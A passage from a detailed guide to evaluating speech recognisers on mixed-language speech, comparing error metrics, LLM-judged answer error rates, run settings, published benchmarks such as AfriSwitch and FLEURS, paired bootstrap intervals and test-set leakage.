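| BERTScore | 0.939 | 0.804 | 0.135 |

The threefold figure comes from dividing 46.6 by 13.5, but the two numbers are on different scales. A useless transcript has a WER of around 100%, whereas BERTScore rarely gets near 0, because even unrelated sentences have some similarity. Azure's output "Azam Neville, Comet, Liquid", which lost nearly the whole Egyptian sentence about committing code, still had a BERTScore of 0.678.

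A common correction rescales scores so that unrelated sentences get about 0, but Abdoli and colleagues did not apply it. If 0.678 were set to 0, Scribe v2 would score 0.81 and Chirp 3 would score 0.39, a gap of 42 points, which is almost the same as on WER. This is only a rough illustration, because 0.678 comes from a single transcript that still got three English terms right. Unrelated sentences would probably score lower than that, which would make the gap somewhat smaller.

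WER may still exaggerate the gap, because Chirp 3 wrote many English words in Arabic letters and a reader would accept most of them. Measuring this requires scoring the same outputs twice on one scale, with and without credit for acceptable spellings. When Bhogale and colleagues did this for Indian languages, the gap between two systems shrank by more than a third. For cases where script matters to the user, Abdoli and colleagues recommend adding a WER that ignores it, which would show whether WER exaggerates the gap for Arabic.

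BERTScore can also rank the wrong transcript higher. On the Persian sentence about a *final exam*, Azure's version with "my dear file" had the highest BERTScore of the four, 0.901, and Scribe v2's version, which kept the exam, had the lowest, 0.848. WER also ranks the wrong transcript higher on this sentence, so reporting both scores would not have revealed the error. This is only one utterance, and the researchers chose it because the two scores differed so much on it, but BERTScore is supposed to handle such cases better.

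WER and BERTScore also don't always rank systems the same way. On German, Scribe v2 beats Chirp 3 on WER (1.8% against 4.1%) but loses on BERTScore (0.961 against 0.964). Averaged over all four language pairs, gpt-4o-transcribe is slightly ahead of Chirp 3 on WER and slightly behind on BERTScore. The two scores give the same ranking when systems are far apart, but then a buyer hardly needs the second score.

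### Scores that use a language model as a judge

Other scores use a language model to judge whether a transcript has kept the meaning. In *LASER* (2025), the model grades each transcript by a rubric with worked examples, so that a harmless difference in a word's ending counts less than a wrong word. Its grades for Indian languages agreed closely with human ratings. Semantic WER, which Gupta and colleagues report alongside ordinary WER, counts only the differences that change the meaning.

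Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, start from the fact that many applications now pass the transcript to a language model, which can repair some errors by itself. Their answer error rate (AER) measures whether the model can still answer questions about what the speaker said. Gupta and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

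1. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, writes three questions about the reference transcript.
2. GPT-4.1 answers them twice, once from the reference and once from the recogniser's output.
3. Gemma 4 compares the two sets of answers. AER is the share of questions on which they differ.

For the invented hospital call, the questions might be what the caller wants to cancel, why, and which day the problem concerns.

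| Output | WER | PIER | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without *appointment* and *ride* | 20% | 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| B, with two small slips in the Spanish | 20% | 0% | 0/3 = 0% |
| C, without *no* and *para* | 20% | 0% | 1/3 = 33% |

Only AER separates all three. It also ignores differences of script. Gemini 3 Flash wrote Mandarin in traditional characters, while the references used simplified ones. Converting its output to simplified characters lowered its WER from 16.7% to 9.0%, but its AER was 5.9% before and after. In that case, a tester could also have removed the effect of script with a free conversion program.

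AER depends on which questions the model generates. An error in a part of the sentence that none of the three questions covers doesn't affect the score. The answers can also be better than a real phone system would give, because GPT-4.1 may guess a garbled word that the system's simpler software would miss.

To check the method, Gupta and colleagues had two or three people per language judge whether the reference contained an answer to each question, and each person approved at least 97.5% of the questions. When the researchers reran the answering and judging steps, the verdict changed on only 19 of 2,754 questions (0.7%) in the four European language pairs. But the four best systems on Spanish–English are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order could depend on chance.

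Repeating the test with the same models also cannot reveal a bias they show every time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a different judge might rank the systems differently. A tester can check this by scoring the same outputs with a second judge from another company.

The bigger risk is a judge that handles the language poorly. Ashungafac and colleagues considered letting a language model correct each system's output before scoring, but decided against it because the results would then partly measure how well the correcting model handled each language. The same objection applies to a judge. Gupta and colleagues tested only languages that are among the ones language models handle best, so their checks offer little reassurance to someone testing Yoruba or Hijazi Arabic.

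Scoring by meaning can also overlook changes that matter to some users. If a recogniser translates mixed speech into English, as Whisper tends to, or replaces dialect with the standard language, the transcript may still give the right answers to all the questions. WER and PIER are better measures for users who need the speaker's own words.

Anyone using a judge on a new language or dialect can test it on about a hundred transcripts. Two native speakers mark whether each transcript keeps the meaning, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge's verdicts differ from theirs much more often than theirs differ from each other, its scores are not usable for that language or dialect.

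## Running the systems and reading the results

Two testers can get different error rates from the same recogniser on the same recordings if they run it differently. Some choices about how to run it change the error rate by more than the gap between competing products.

### Telling the system the language

Most recognisers can either detect the language or accept it as a setting. No single language setting is right for mixed speech, and testers have handled this in different ways.

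Ashungafac and colleagues told every system the matrix language of each AfriSwitch utterance. They call this optimistic, since a real service seldom knows the language in advance, and expect the systems to do worse without the hint. That expectation is doubtful for mixed speech. On the German videos that Ugan and colleagues used, setting Whisper to German slightly raised its word error rate (WER) and made it much worse on English-derived words. In a comparison by AssemblyAI, which sells recognisers, Cohere Transcribe ran with its language fixed and had an error rate of 5.0% on clean speech, among the lowest, and 29.4% on mixed speech.

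Abdoli and colleagues ran three of their four main systems without any information about the language. The fourth, Azure Speech, needs a list of candidate languages, so they gave it four for each test set. Azure came last despite this extra information.

It is safest to run each system both with and without telling it the language. Mistral did this for its new recogniser in December 2026, on single-language FLEURS recordings. According to Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, the larger version of the model tied with Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 and beat Whisper large-v3, Scribe v2 and two other systems in both settings. For mixed speech, newer products can also be given several languages at once. A recent version of ElevenLabs' developer guide, *Transcription*, describes this option for Scribe v3, the successor to Scribe v2. None of the tests in this section used it.

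### Prompts, word lists and other options

Audio language models also need a written instruction, and in the English–Yoruba study a more direct instruction lowered one model's WER by 32 points. A tester should choose the wording using a few recordings outside the test set, then keep it fixed. Trying ten prompts on the test set and reporting the best result makes the model look better than it will be in use.

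A list of expected words is also a kind of prompt. Scribe v2 accepts up to 1,000 terms for recorded audio, according to the earlier edition of ElevenLabs' *Transcription*. The hypothetical Houston hospital could list the names of its doctors and the medicines it prescribes. It should give the same list to every system that accepts one and should not build the list from the reference transcripts.

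Smaller options matter as well:

- **Clean-up.** Scribe has a mode that removes fillers and false starts. If the reference keeps them, each one counts as a deletion.
- **Live or recorded.** ElevenLabs and Mistral both offer separate models for live speech, so a score for one says little about the other.
- **Language detection.** Azure's continuous mode helped most on the German–English utterances, where it lowered the WER from 20.5% to 17.1%.

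### Languages a system does not support

Abdoli and colleagues tested Deepgram's Nova-3 only on German, but their overall results list its WER of 5.0% next to 13.2% for Scribe v2, which also transcribed other language pairs. This makes Nova-3 look better, although Scribe v2 had a WER of 1.8% on German. Mistral avoided this problem by averaging over the 45 languages that all the compared systems support, out of the 53 that its own model covers. But that average doesn't help a buyer who needs one of the other eight.

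ElevenLabs' marketing pages for Igbo and Amharic give Deepgram's older Nova-2 a WER of exactly 100.0%, the same score an empty transcript would get. Nova-2 was presumably never meant for those languages. The figure helps someone who needs Amharic rule out Nova-2, but it would distort an average. A tester can report such results in a separate column marked "not supported".

### Versions and dates

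The model behind a product name can change. According to Deepgram's *Nova-3 Multilingual Improvements*, the company updated the multilingual Nova-3 model in February 2026, with the largest gains on code-switching. Customers did not have to change anything, so tests run in January and March would have used different models under the same name.

Testers should write down the exact model name, the date and every setting, and keep the raw output so they can rescore everything if a normalisation rule turns out to be wrong. Ashungafac and colleagues kept raw output for only four of their five systems and do not say which ElevenLabs model they tested.

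### ServiceNow's bilingual helpdesk calls

ServiceNow ran its test because a customer with many bilingual callers asked how its voice agents would handle them. The study, which Hugging Face published in June 2026, started from helpdesk and personnel utterances that existed both in English and in Spanish, French, Canadian French or German. The researchers kept utterances of 12 to 40 words with at least three ordinary nouns, verbs or adjectives that could be switched between languages. They dropped utterances made up mostly of email addresses, ID numbers and similar items.

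GPT-5 then wrote a mixed version of each utterance, and an ElevenLabs synthesiser voiced it. A linguist who was a native speaker of the matrix language reviewed every one. The finished set has 918 utterances, ranging from 173 for German to 298 for French.

Seven systems transcribed them with automatic language detection. Scribe v2 and AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro tied on Spanish–English, and Scribe led on the other three pairs. Gemini 3 Flash came third and Whisper large-v3 turbo came last, with Nova-3, Voxtral Small and Parakeet in between.

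The size of Scribe's lead is unclear. The researchers describe it as narrow and put it at 0.02 to 0.13 "percentage points", but they write Whisper's error rates as fractions, from 0.16 to 0.61. If the lead is also a fraction, it would be 2 to 13 percentage points, and 13 points is not narrow.

Scoring by meaning changed the ranking, moving Gemini ahead of Universal-3 Pro on answer error rate (AER). Nova-3 ranked in the middle on Semantic WER but last or second to last on AER for every pair, apparently because its mistakes fell on the names, dates and case numbers needed to answer the questions.

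#### The cost of switching

The researchers compared each mixed utterance with its two single-language versions. For each system they calculated:

**cost of switching = WER on the mixed version − WER on a single-language version**

Scribe v2, Gemini 3 Flash and Universal-3 Pro lost little accuracy on mixed-language speech, and the weaker systems lost much more. The loss was almost always larger relative to English-only speech than to speech in the other language alone, because most systems transcribe English better.

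Some details of this result are inconsistent. The researchers report that Scribe did better on mixed speech than on the matrix language alone, but also that Whisper was the only system to do so. They report that Whisper's WER was 0.85 higher on the German pair than on English, although its highest WER on mixed speech was 0.61. A difference in WER cannot exceed the larger of the two rates, so either the two figures were averaged differently or one is wrong. The broad pattern does not depend on either detail.

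#### Switch count and mixing density

The researchers also used two regressions to study which utterances go wrong. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding the others constant. One regression predicted whether an utterance had any error, and the other predicted the WER of the utterances that did. Separating these outcomes makes sense because a good system transcribes many utterances perfectly. Both regressions used the number of switches, the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) and the length of the utterance as factors.

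As described earlier, these regressions linked the number of switches to whether an error occurred, and the CMI to how large the errors were. Each extra switch may give the system another chance to make an error, while heavier mixing leaves it with less of the matrix language to rely on. The agreement between the seven systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all transcribed the same utterances and the links were less consistent in some language pairs.

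The study does not establish why errors concentrated on the English words. The researchers could investigate this by scoring the same words in their existing all-English recordings. If a system gets *payroll* wrong in both versions, the word is difficult, but if it does so only in the mixed version, switching languages is the likelier cause.

ServiceNow concludes that code-switching is becoming a normal condition for the best systems. That may be true for synthetic voices speaking four varieties of well-resourced European languages, but it doesn't extend to African languages.

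### AfriSwitch's five systems

Ashungafac and colleagues have so far scored 12 of AfriSwitch's 16 languages and varieties. The table gives WERs from August 2026, rounded to one decimal place, with the lowest in each row in bold. The systems are ordered from best average to worst, and the languages from Sahara V2.5's lowest error rate to its highest.

| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual 7B | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs | Sahara V2 |
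|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | **24.6%** | 52.0% | 45.1% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
| Afrikaans | 26.5% | 30.4% | 36.9% | **26.0%** | 59.1% |
| Wolof | **28.3%** | 36.8% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 43.2% |
| Kinyarwanda | **30.7%** | 60.4% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 56.3% |
| Hausa | **31.8%** | 39.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | **32.8%** | 42.7% | 38.8% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| Swahili | **34.1%** | 39.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% | 43.3% |
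| Akan | 36.7% | 37.4% | 52.8% | 78.8% | **34.5%** |
| Luganda | **43.9%** | 85.3% | 96.0% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Yoruba | **45.5%** | 70.3% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Igbo | **46.9%** | 75.5% | 75.9% | 65.4% | 83.6% |
| Zulu | 49.3% | **48.2%** | 50.8% | 62.0% | 81.0% |
| Average | **35.9%** | 51.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 59.9% |

The researchers write that Sahara V2.5 is best on ten of the twelve languages, but their figures show nine. The count reaches ten only if it includes the older Sahara version, which is best on Akan. The average gives Afrikaans, with 198 utterances, the same weight as Yoruba, with 1,877.

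Ashungafac and colleagues conclude that training aimed at African languages predicts accuracy better than a model's size or its number of languages. Sahara V2.5 supports this, but Sahara V2, which they also describe as optimised for Africa, has the worst average of the five. The changes between the two versions evidently matter more than whether a model is described as optimised for Africa.

Intron, which makes Sahara and employs the researchers, did not release the normalisation rules used in its comparison. The researchers applied the same rules to every system, but if Intron trained Sahara on transcripts that spell words the way the references do, Sahara would lose fewer points for spelling. That probably would not account for a 15-point lead. The recordings are public, so anyone who can work with speakers of these languages can write new rules and check.

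### 13.2% in one benchmark, 56.5% in another

ElevenLabs came first in Abdoli and colleagues' test, with an average WER of 13.2%. Three months later, it came fourth of five on AfriSwitch, with a WER of 56.48%.

| | Abdoli and colleagues | AfriSwitch |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scribe v2 | Not named |
| Languages mixed with English | Egyptian and Saudi Arabic, Persian, German | Twelve African languages |
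| Speech | Native speakers performing transcripts in quiet rooms | YouTube videos and podcasts |
| Language setting | Automatic | Matrix language given |
| Tone marks and other accents | No African tone languages | Kept, so missing ones count as errors |

Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in languages. ElevenLabs publishes a range of WERs for each supported language: up to 5% for German, 5–10% for Persian, 10–20% for Arabic, and 25–50% for Amharic, Igbo, Luganda, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The upper ends of these ranges average about 14% for the four pairs that Abdoli and colleagues tested and 39% for the nine AfriSwitch languages on the list.

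The company's marketing pages *Free Igbo Speech to Text Transcription*, *Free Wolof Speech to Text Transcription* and *Free Amharic Speech to Text Transcription* give WERs for the older Scribe v1 on FLEURS, which has no mixed-language speech.

| Language | FLEURS, Scribe v1 | AfriSwitch, ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 29.9% | 51.80% |
| Wolof | 40.7% | 66.39% |
| Igbo | 43.4% | 65.37% |

Roughly three-fifths of the AfriSwitch error rate was already present in speech without language switching. The other 22 to 26 points could come from spontaneous speech, language mixing, recording quality or the scoring of accents, and we can't separate these effects using these figures.

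Unsupported languages do not explain it. ElevenLabs does not list Kinyarwanda, Akan or Nigerian Pidgin as supported, but its AfriSwitch average rises slightly, to 57.4%, when those three are excluded. Utterance difficulty does not explain it either, because Abdoli and colleagues deliberately chose hard utterances.

Scribe v2 also had a WER of 2.3% on the AA-WER v2.0 benchmark, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. AssemblyAI measured Scribe v2 at 8.6% on mixed speech and its own newest model at 6.2%. All of these figures can be correct. A buyer should first look for a test whose languages and recordings resemble their own, then check who ran it. Intron, AssemblyAI and Mistral each published a comparison in which their own system came first or tied for first.

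### Comparing two systems with a paired bootstrap

Suppose the hospital finds that system A has a WER of 18.0% and system B 20.4%. With different callers, B might have had the lower WER. A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference depends on which callers were in the test.

In this invented example, eight callers say 250 words each, and both systems transcribe the same recordings.

| Caller | Spanish variety | Errors by A | Errors by B | Difference |
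|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mexican | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| 2 | Honduran | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| 3 | Mexican | 40 | 47 | 7 |
| 4 | Mexican | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| 5 | Honduran | 90 | 108 | 18 |
| 6 | Mexican | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| 7 | Mexican | 48 | 46 | −2 |
| 8 | Honduran | 37 | 43 | 6 |
| All | | 360 | 408 | 48 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw eight callers at random from the list, allowing repeats. One draw might be callers 5, 2, 2, 7, 1, 8, 4 and 3.
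2. Add up each system's errors and the words for those callers, and calculate both WERs. Here A has 380 errors in 2,000 words (19.0%) and B has 430 (21.5%).
3. Write down the difference, 2.5 points.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and sort the differences. The range that holds the middle 95% of them is the confidence interval.

For these callers, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.2 points. It excludes zero, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to which callers happened to be sampled.

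The paired comparison makes this visible. Separate intervals would be roughly 13% to 23% for A and 14% to 27% for B, and their overlap would suggest that the test was inconclusive. But Caller 5 is hard for both systems, so drawing that caller raises both WERs together, and the difference between them changes much less than either rate.

The bootstrap should resample callers, not utterances, for the same reason that the number of speakers matters more than the number of words. Liu and Peng call resampling that keeps related speech together a blockwise bootstrap. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) used a statistical model to group only those utterances of a speaker that seem to depend on one another. Its intervals were wider than those from resampling single utterances and narrower than those from resampling whole blocks. On one test set, resampling single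 utterances gave an interval of 3.54% to 4.00%, which the researchers consider too narrow.

Okocha and Grant compared Kimi-Audio and Parakeet on 1,000 paired draws of utterances and found them practically tied on WER. The interval for the difference, −0.67 to 1.12 points, included zero.

Eight callers are too few even for this method, which tends to give overly narrow intervals when there are few speakers. The forty callers suggested earlier would be much safer. Comparing many systems also increases the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Eight systems make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would still be expected to show a "significant" difference at the 95% level.

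A real difference in accuracy may also be too small to matter. Abdoli and colleagues point out that prices per minute vary about tenfold between providers and that the most accurate systems can be too slow for live use. The hospital might reasonably choose B if it costs a tenth as much and its extra errors are not concentrated among the same patients.

### Breaking results down by speaker and variety

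In the invented example, system A has a WER of 14.2% for the Mexican callers and 24.3% for the Honduran callers, while system B has 15.8% and 28.1%. Choosing B over A would raise WER by 1.5 points for the Mexican callers and 3.9 points for the Honduran callers.

This result is uncertain because one Honduran caller, number 5, accounts for half of A's errors in that group. Without that caller, A's error rate for the group falls to 18.4%. The hospital should listen to the recording before drawing conclusions about Honduran Spanish, because the line may have been bad, the caller may have spoken very fast, or the system may have detected the wrong language. The hospital should then recruit more Honduran callers.

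An average over speakers also doesn't show how many people get a poor transcript. A's overall WER is 18.0%, but six of the eight callers are below 20% and one is at 36%. If the report gives the share of callers above a limit, such as 25%, the hospital can see how many patients it would have to serve another way.

Some breakdowns reveal much larger differences than others. In Okocha and Grant's test, the word error rate of the stronger systems rose from about 42% on mostly English utterances to 65% on balanced ones and 83% on mostly Yoruba ones. It also varied by about ten points between topics, with science, sports and fashion the hardest. The rates for men and women were nearly the same, at 68.9% and 68.4%. A tester who broke the results down only by sex would have missed the much higher error rate on mostly Yoruba speech.

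## Choosing between a broad benchmark and a local test set

A local test set resembles the speech a system will have to transcribe, but it is expensive to make and covers only one group of speakers. The table compares FLEURS with the set proposed for the invented Houston hospital.

| | FLEURS | The hospital's local set |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing languages | The same sentences in 102 languages | One language pair |
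| Closeness to real use | Formal sentences read aloud | Callers' own words, over the hospital's phone system |
| Cost to the tester | Running the systems | About 27 hours of transcription work, plus recruiting and recording |
| Size | Nearly 3 hours and 16,000 words per language | Just over an hour and 10,000 words from 40 callers |
| Leakage into training data | Likely, because anyone can download the recordings and transcripts | Unlikely while the set stays private |
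| Ageing | Error rates on major languages are already too low to separate the best systems | Callers, topics and phone equipment change, but the hospital can record more |

### The case for breadth

To find out which languages a system handles badly, a tester needs a test built the same way in all of them. In the early results that Conneau and colleagues published with FLEURS, their better recogniser had an average character error rate (CER) of 10.7% on 25 Western European languages and 15.6% on 20 languages of sub-Saharan Africa. Separate local tests could not have supported this comparison, because their topics, recording conditions and spelling rules would have differed.

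A broad benchmark also saves work. A developer whose product covers a hundred languages would need native speakers of each one and about 2,700 hours of transcription to build sets like the hospital's for all of them.

People build local sets mostly for languages that already get attention. In Agro and colleagues' review of 127 papers on mixed-language speech, Mandarin, Hindi and Arabic, each mixed with English, together account for about 76% of the papers. About 5% deal with Japanese and English, but none of these uses or releases a dedicated collection of mixed Japanese–English speech, and most rely on synthetic mixtures.

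The results are also hard to combine. The best published results in the review are a mixed error rate of 6.2% on TALCS, a Mandarin–English collection, and a word error rate (WER) of 48.4% on the Bangor Miami recordings. These two figures do not show how much harder the Miami conversations are, because the measures, recordings and systems all differ. Agro and colleagues report that researchers often have not repeated earlier successes on newer datasets. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments in about 23% of the papers, because the data is proprietary or unspecified. The review covers papers published up to 2024, so it does not include newer multi-language tests such as CS-FLEURS and AfriSwitch.

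### Does a FLEURS ranking hold elsewhere?

If FLEURS ranked systems in the same order as a more specific test, many testers could skip building the specific test. The best evidence that it can comes from *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026), a study of how well multilingual recognisers learn new languages.

Zolkepli trained 24 open models further on a collection of speech in 50 languages with little data, then tested them on 25 clips per language from the same collection. Zolkepli also tested them on FLEURS to check that they had learned the languages and not just features of that collection. The two tests shared eleven languages, but the collection included FLEURS clips for seven of them, which left only Finnish, Gujarati, Lingala and Shona for an independent check.

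On these four languages, FLEURS ranked the trained models almost exactly as Zolkepli's own test did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be an identical order). The median model also kept 79% of its improvement when tested on FLEURS, although the texts, speakers and microphones were all different. Someone choosing a model to train on one of these languages would have made nearly the same choice using FLEURS, which is free.

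There are two reasons not to expect such close agreement in general. After training, the models' error rates ranged from 9.5% to 35.9% across the 50 languages, and almost any test would detect differences that large. A buyer usually has to choose between systems that are much closer in quality. The collection also contains some speech read aloud, including Bible readings, so it may resemble FLEURS more than a phone call would.

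Agreement is much weaker when the other test consists of spontaneous speech. Tu and colleagues ran the same eleven or twelve systems on FLEURS and on the online video in GigaSpeechBench, in eight languages or regional varieties. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from their published error rates, ranges from 0.04 for Thai to 0.70 for Malay. Much of the disagreement comes from gpt-4o-transcribe, which had the lowest error rate on Thai in FLEURS and the highest on Thai video. For Egyptian Arabic, where the FLEURS sentences are in Modern Standard Arabic, Whisper ranked second of twelve on FLEURS and tenth on the videos.

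Error rates change too. Of the systems run on both Malay tests, Google's Chirp 3 was the best on each, but its WER was 3.9% on FLEURS and 29.0% on video. FLEURS would have helped a buyer choose Chirp 3 but not decide whether it was good enough.

Zolkepli tested mixed speech using synthetic CS-FLEURS recordings that mix English into five of the languages. The median trained model had a CER of 36.2% on these and 15.0% on unmixed FLEURS recordings of the same languages. Training lowered the error rate on mixed speech for 17 of 20 models. But in Gujarati, Burmese and Tajik, which do not use Latin letters, the median model wrote only 1% of the English words in English, down from 12% before training. Zolkepli told each model to expect the non-English language, which probably made this worse. A developer who tested only on FLEURS would have seen the models improve and missed the loss of the English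 words.

### Improvements that stay within one collection

A developer who keeps adjusting a system to do better on a local test set may only be fitting the system to that set's microphones, topics and transcribers.

Zolkepli saw this happen with Malay. The training data was 60 hours of call-centre recordings belonging to Scicom, the company where Zolkepli works. The public benchmark covered twelve kinds of Malay speech, from phone calls to singing. Between the smallest Whisper model's second and tenth passes through the training data, its error rate on held-out Scicom calls fell from 39.7% to 30.9%, while its error rate on the public benchmark rose from 28.4% to 36.6%.

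Another model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had a higher error rate even on the phone calls in the public benchmark, where it rose from 7.3% to 11.5%. Zolkepli attributes this to training on one call centre, which leads a model to transcribe speech the way that centre's transcribers do.

Training on a narrow collection did not always make models worse. Whisper large-v3 improved from 8.9% to 6.0% on the public benchmark, and 18 of the 24 models improved by at least half a point. The held-out calls could not show which models had improved in general and which had only adapted to Scicom's calls. That difference matters to a company that plans to sell the system to others, though it may not matter to one that will only transcribe its own calls.

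Ugan and Waibel make a similar argument about research on mixed speech. Many studies report lower error rates on a single mixed-language collection, such as SEAME or ArzEn. Ugan and Waibel argue that one can't tell from such a result whether a model handles language switches better or has overfit to the sound and wording of that collection. In June 2026 they therefore tested their adapted versions of Whisper on German-only and English-only speech as well as mixed speech.

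The extra checks revealed damage that the point-of-interest error rate (PIER) did not show. The gentler method, trained on 1,000 synthetic utterances, reduced PIER on the English words in German sentences from 26.6% to 23.6%. But word error rate (WER) rose from 8.5% to 11.6% on German alone and from 13.6% to 15.0% on English alone. With 246,000 utterances, PIER fell further and WER on English alone returned to 13.6%, but WER on German alone was still slightly above the original 8.5%. Standard further training on the same 246,000 utterances raised WER on English alone to 33.2%.

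Ugan and Waibel report that their method reduced errors on the switched words (PIER) by 32.87% and overall WER by 5.31%, but these figures come from two different versions of the model. The version trained on 1,000 strictly filtered utterances produced the PIER figure. The version trained on all 246,000 produced the WER figure and reduced PIER by 21.6%. They also tested the adapted models on the German YouTube videos from their earlier work, where the gentler method stayed close to the original Whisper's accuracy, so the gain on sentences read aloud did not carry over to conversation.

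### Test recordings in the training data

Developers can train on test recordings without knowing it, because large speech collections often repackage smaller ones. By comparing lengths, Zolkepli found that 151 of the 1,250 test clips came from FLEURS. Each clip of a FLEURS sentence matched the length of a FLEURS recording of that sentence to within 0.02 seconds. For Tajik, 181 of 200 FLEURS test clips contained a sentence that was also in Zolkepli's training data, so a FLEURS score for Tajik would have meant little.

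The risk is greater for languages with little written material, because datasets in those languages draw on the same few texts. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, a 2026 study of West Frisian, dealt with this by recording new speech from unpublished text.

Local test sets can also leak into training data once they are public. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) deliberately trained Whisper large-v3 on a public Swiss German test set with Standard German references to measure how much a leak could lower WER. On 200 of the utterances it had trained on, Whisper's WER fell from 25.7% to 13.9%. Training on 1,367 hours of other Swiss German speech, mostly broadcasts with subtitles, had lowered it only to 25.6%.

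Akeret concludes that published Swiss German systems reach around 17% mainly by matching the wording habits of their test sets. This is plausible because, by Akeret's count, nearly half of the 25.6% came from acceptable rewording, such as a different past tense. But the evidence against the published systems is uneven. One has the Swiss German test set listed among its training data, while another was tested on a held-out part of its own radio collection, which is common practice. The small gain from the 1,367 hours may also mean that subtitles, which shorten and rephrase speech, are poor training material for this test.

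Even without leaked recordings, a system can score better than it should by reproducing errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) studied eleven open recognisers on VoxPopuli, the European Parliament recordings. About 3% of the words in its English references are wrong. For example, the references systematically omit the "thank you, Mr President" that speakers begin with, and some of the recognisers omit it too, although they can detect it.

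The six models with the lowest WERs, from 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors, while models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Reproducing 30% of the errors instead of 10% lowers a model's WER by about 0.6 points, nearly the whole gap between the sixth-best model and the next. Lebryk and colleagues do not know whether the models reproduce these errors because they were trained on the test data, because they were chosen by their benchmark scores, or for some other reason. They did not examine FLEURS.

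Many of the models also adjusted their spelling to the source of the recording, writing "Mr" for parliamentary speeches and "Mister" for audiobooks. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) treats this as a broader but less serious form of the same problem, because both spellings are correct.

Srivastav and colleagues, who run the Open ASR Leaderboard, say they cannot guarantee that no model has trained on the test recordings. They base each ranking on several datasets, so that an unusually good score on one stands out. They also include at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which companies are less likely to have trained on.

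### Hidden and newly recorded tests

A hidden test keeps the breadth of a benchmark but makes the recordings harder to train on. ML-SUPERB 2.0, the 2025 competition run by Chen and colleagues, covers 149 languages and another 93 accents and dialects, with ten minutes of test audio for each. Teams uploaded their models to a server that ran them and returned only the scores, so they never saw the audio, the reference transcripts or their models' output.

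The competition ranked systems on six measures, including the CER on accents and dialects and the average CER over the 15 languages on which each system did worst. Five systems from three teams entered, and all ranked above the organisers' baselines. The best average CER was 19.3 points lower than the best baseline's, but the best CER on the worst 15 languages was only 4.1 points lower, down from 82.5%. Reporting only the average would have hidden how little the results improved on the worst languages.

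The design has limits, some of which matter a great deal to a buyer:

- **Hidden recordings may still be familiar.** The audio comes from existing collections, and teams could train on almost anything, so a model may have trained on some of the test clips without its developers knowing.
- **Commercial services cannot take part.** Each model has to run on the organisers' server without an internet connection, which rules out products such as Scribe and Azure Speech.
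- **Ten minutes is very little speech.** At a conversational pace it is about 1,500 words, enough to notice that a system fails on a dialect but not to choose between two good ones.
- **Some languages drop out.** Chen and colleagues removed all the Norwegian data because some sources did not say which written standard they used.

Using newly recorded audio is a safer way to keep a test out of training data. Lebryk and colleagues collected European Parliament speeches from June 2026, after all the models had finished training, and followed the procedure used to create VoxPopuli. They then synthesised the same sentences in different voices. The models still tended to reproduce the errors in the reference transcripts when the sentences were in the voices of VoxPopuli's test speakers, but many did so less often with the new speakers' voices.

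This suggests that the copying depends on how the benchmark's own recordings sound. Adding eight seconds of VoxPopuli audio to the new voices raised the rate at which five models copied errors by 4 to 10 percentage points. Keeping the test speakers out of the published training data would probably not have reduced the copying. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in its training data, and the models copied errors no more often for them than for the others.

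A local tester can follow the same principle by recording some new speech after each release. But the tester should not compare the old version's score on old recordings with the new version's score on new ones. Suppose the hospital tests its recogniser in 2026 and again after an update in 2027. These WERs are invented:

| | Calls from 2026 | Calls from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18% | 15% |
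| New version | 19% | 17% |

The new version is worse than the old one on both sets of calls. The hospital's error rate still fell from 18% in its first test to 17% in its latest, because the 2027 calls were easier. If the company has withdrawn the old version, the hospital can still run the new one on the 2026 calls and compare the result with the output it saved from the earlier test.

### Matching the test to the purpose

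Most testers can use both kinds of test. They can narrow the choice of systems with a broad benchmark, which takes little effort, and then use a small local set to find out which remaining system works best for their users.

| Purpose | Test or combination | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product for one region | FLEURS scores to rule out systems that barely work in the language, then a private local set | WER and PIER for each system on the same speakers, broken down by variety |
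| Tracking progress across languages | A broad benchmark with a fixed list of languages, plus some newly recorded speech each year | Each language separately as well as the average, leaving out sets with known faults |
| Finding who is badly served | A broad test with many accents and dialects, such as ML-SUPERB 2.0, then local sets for the groups with the highest error rates | The worst results, not the average |
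| Checking a new version | The existing local set, plus speech recorded after the release | Old and new versions on the same recordings |
| Adapting a recogniser to mixed speech | Mixed recordings from a source that the training data did not use, plus single-language tests | WER and PIER on mixed speech, and WER on each language alone |
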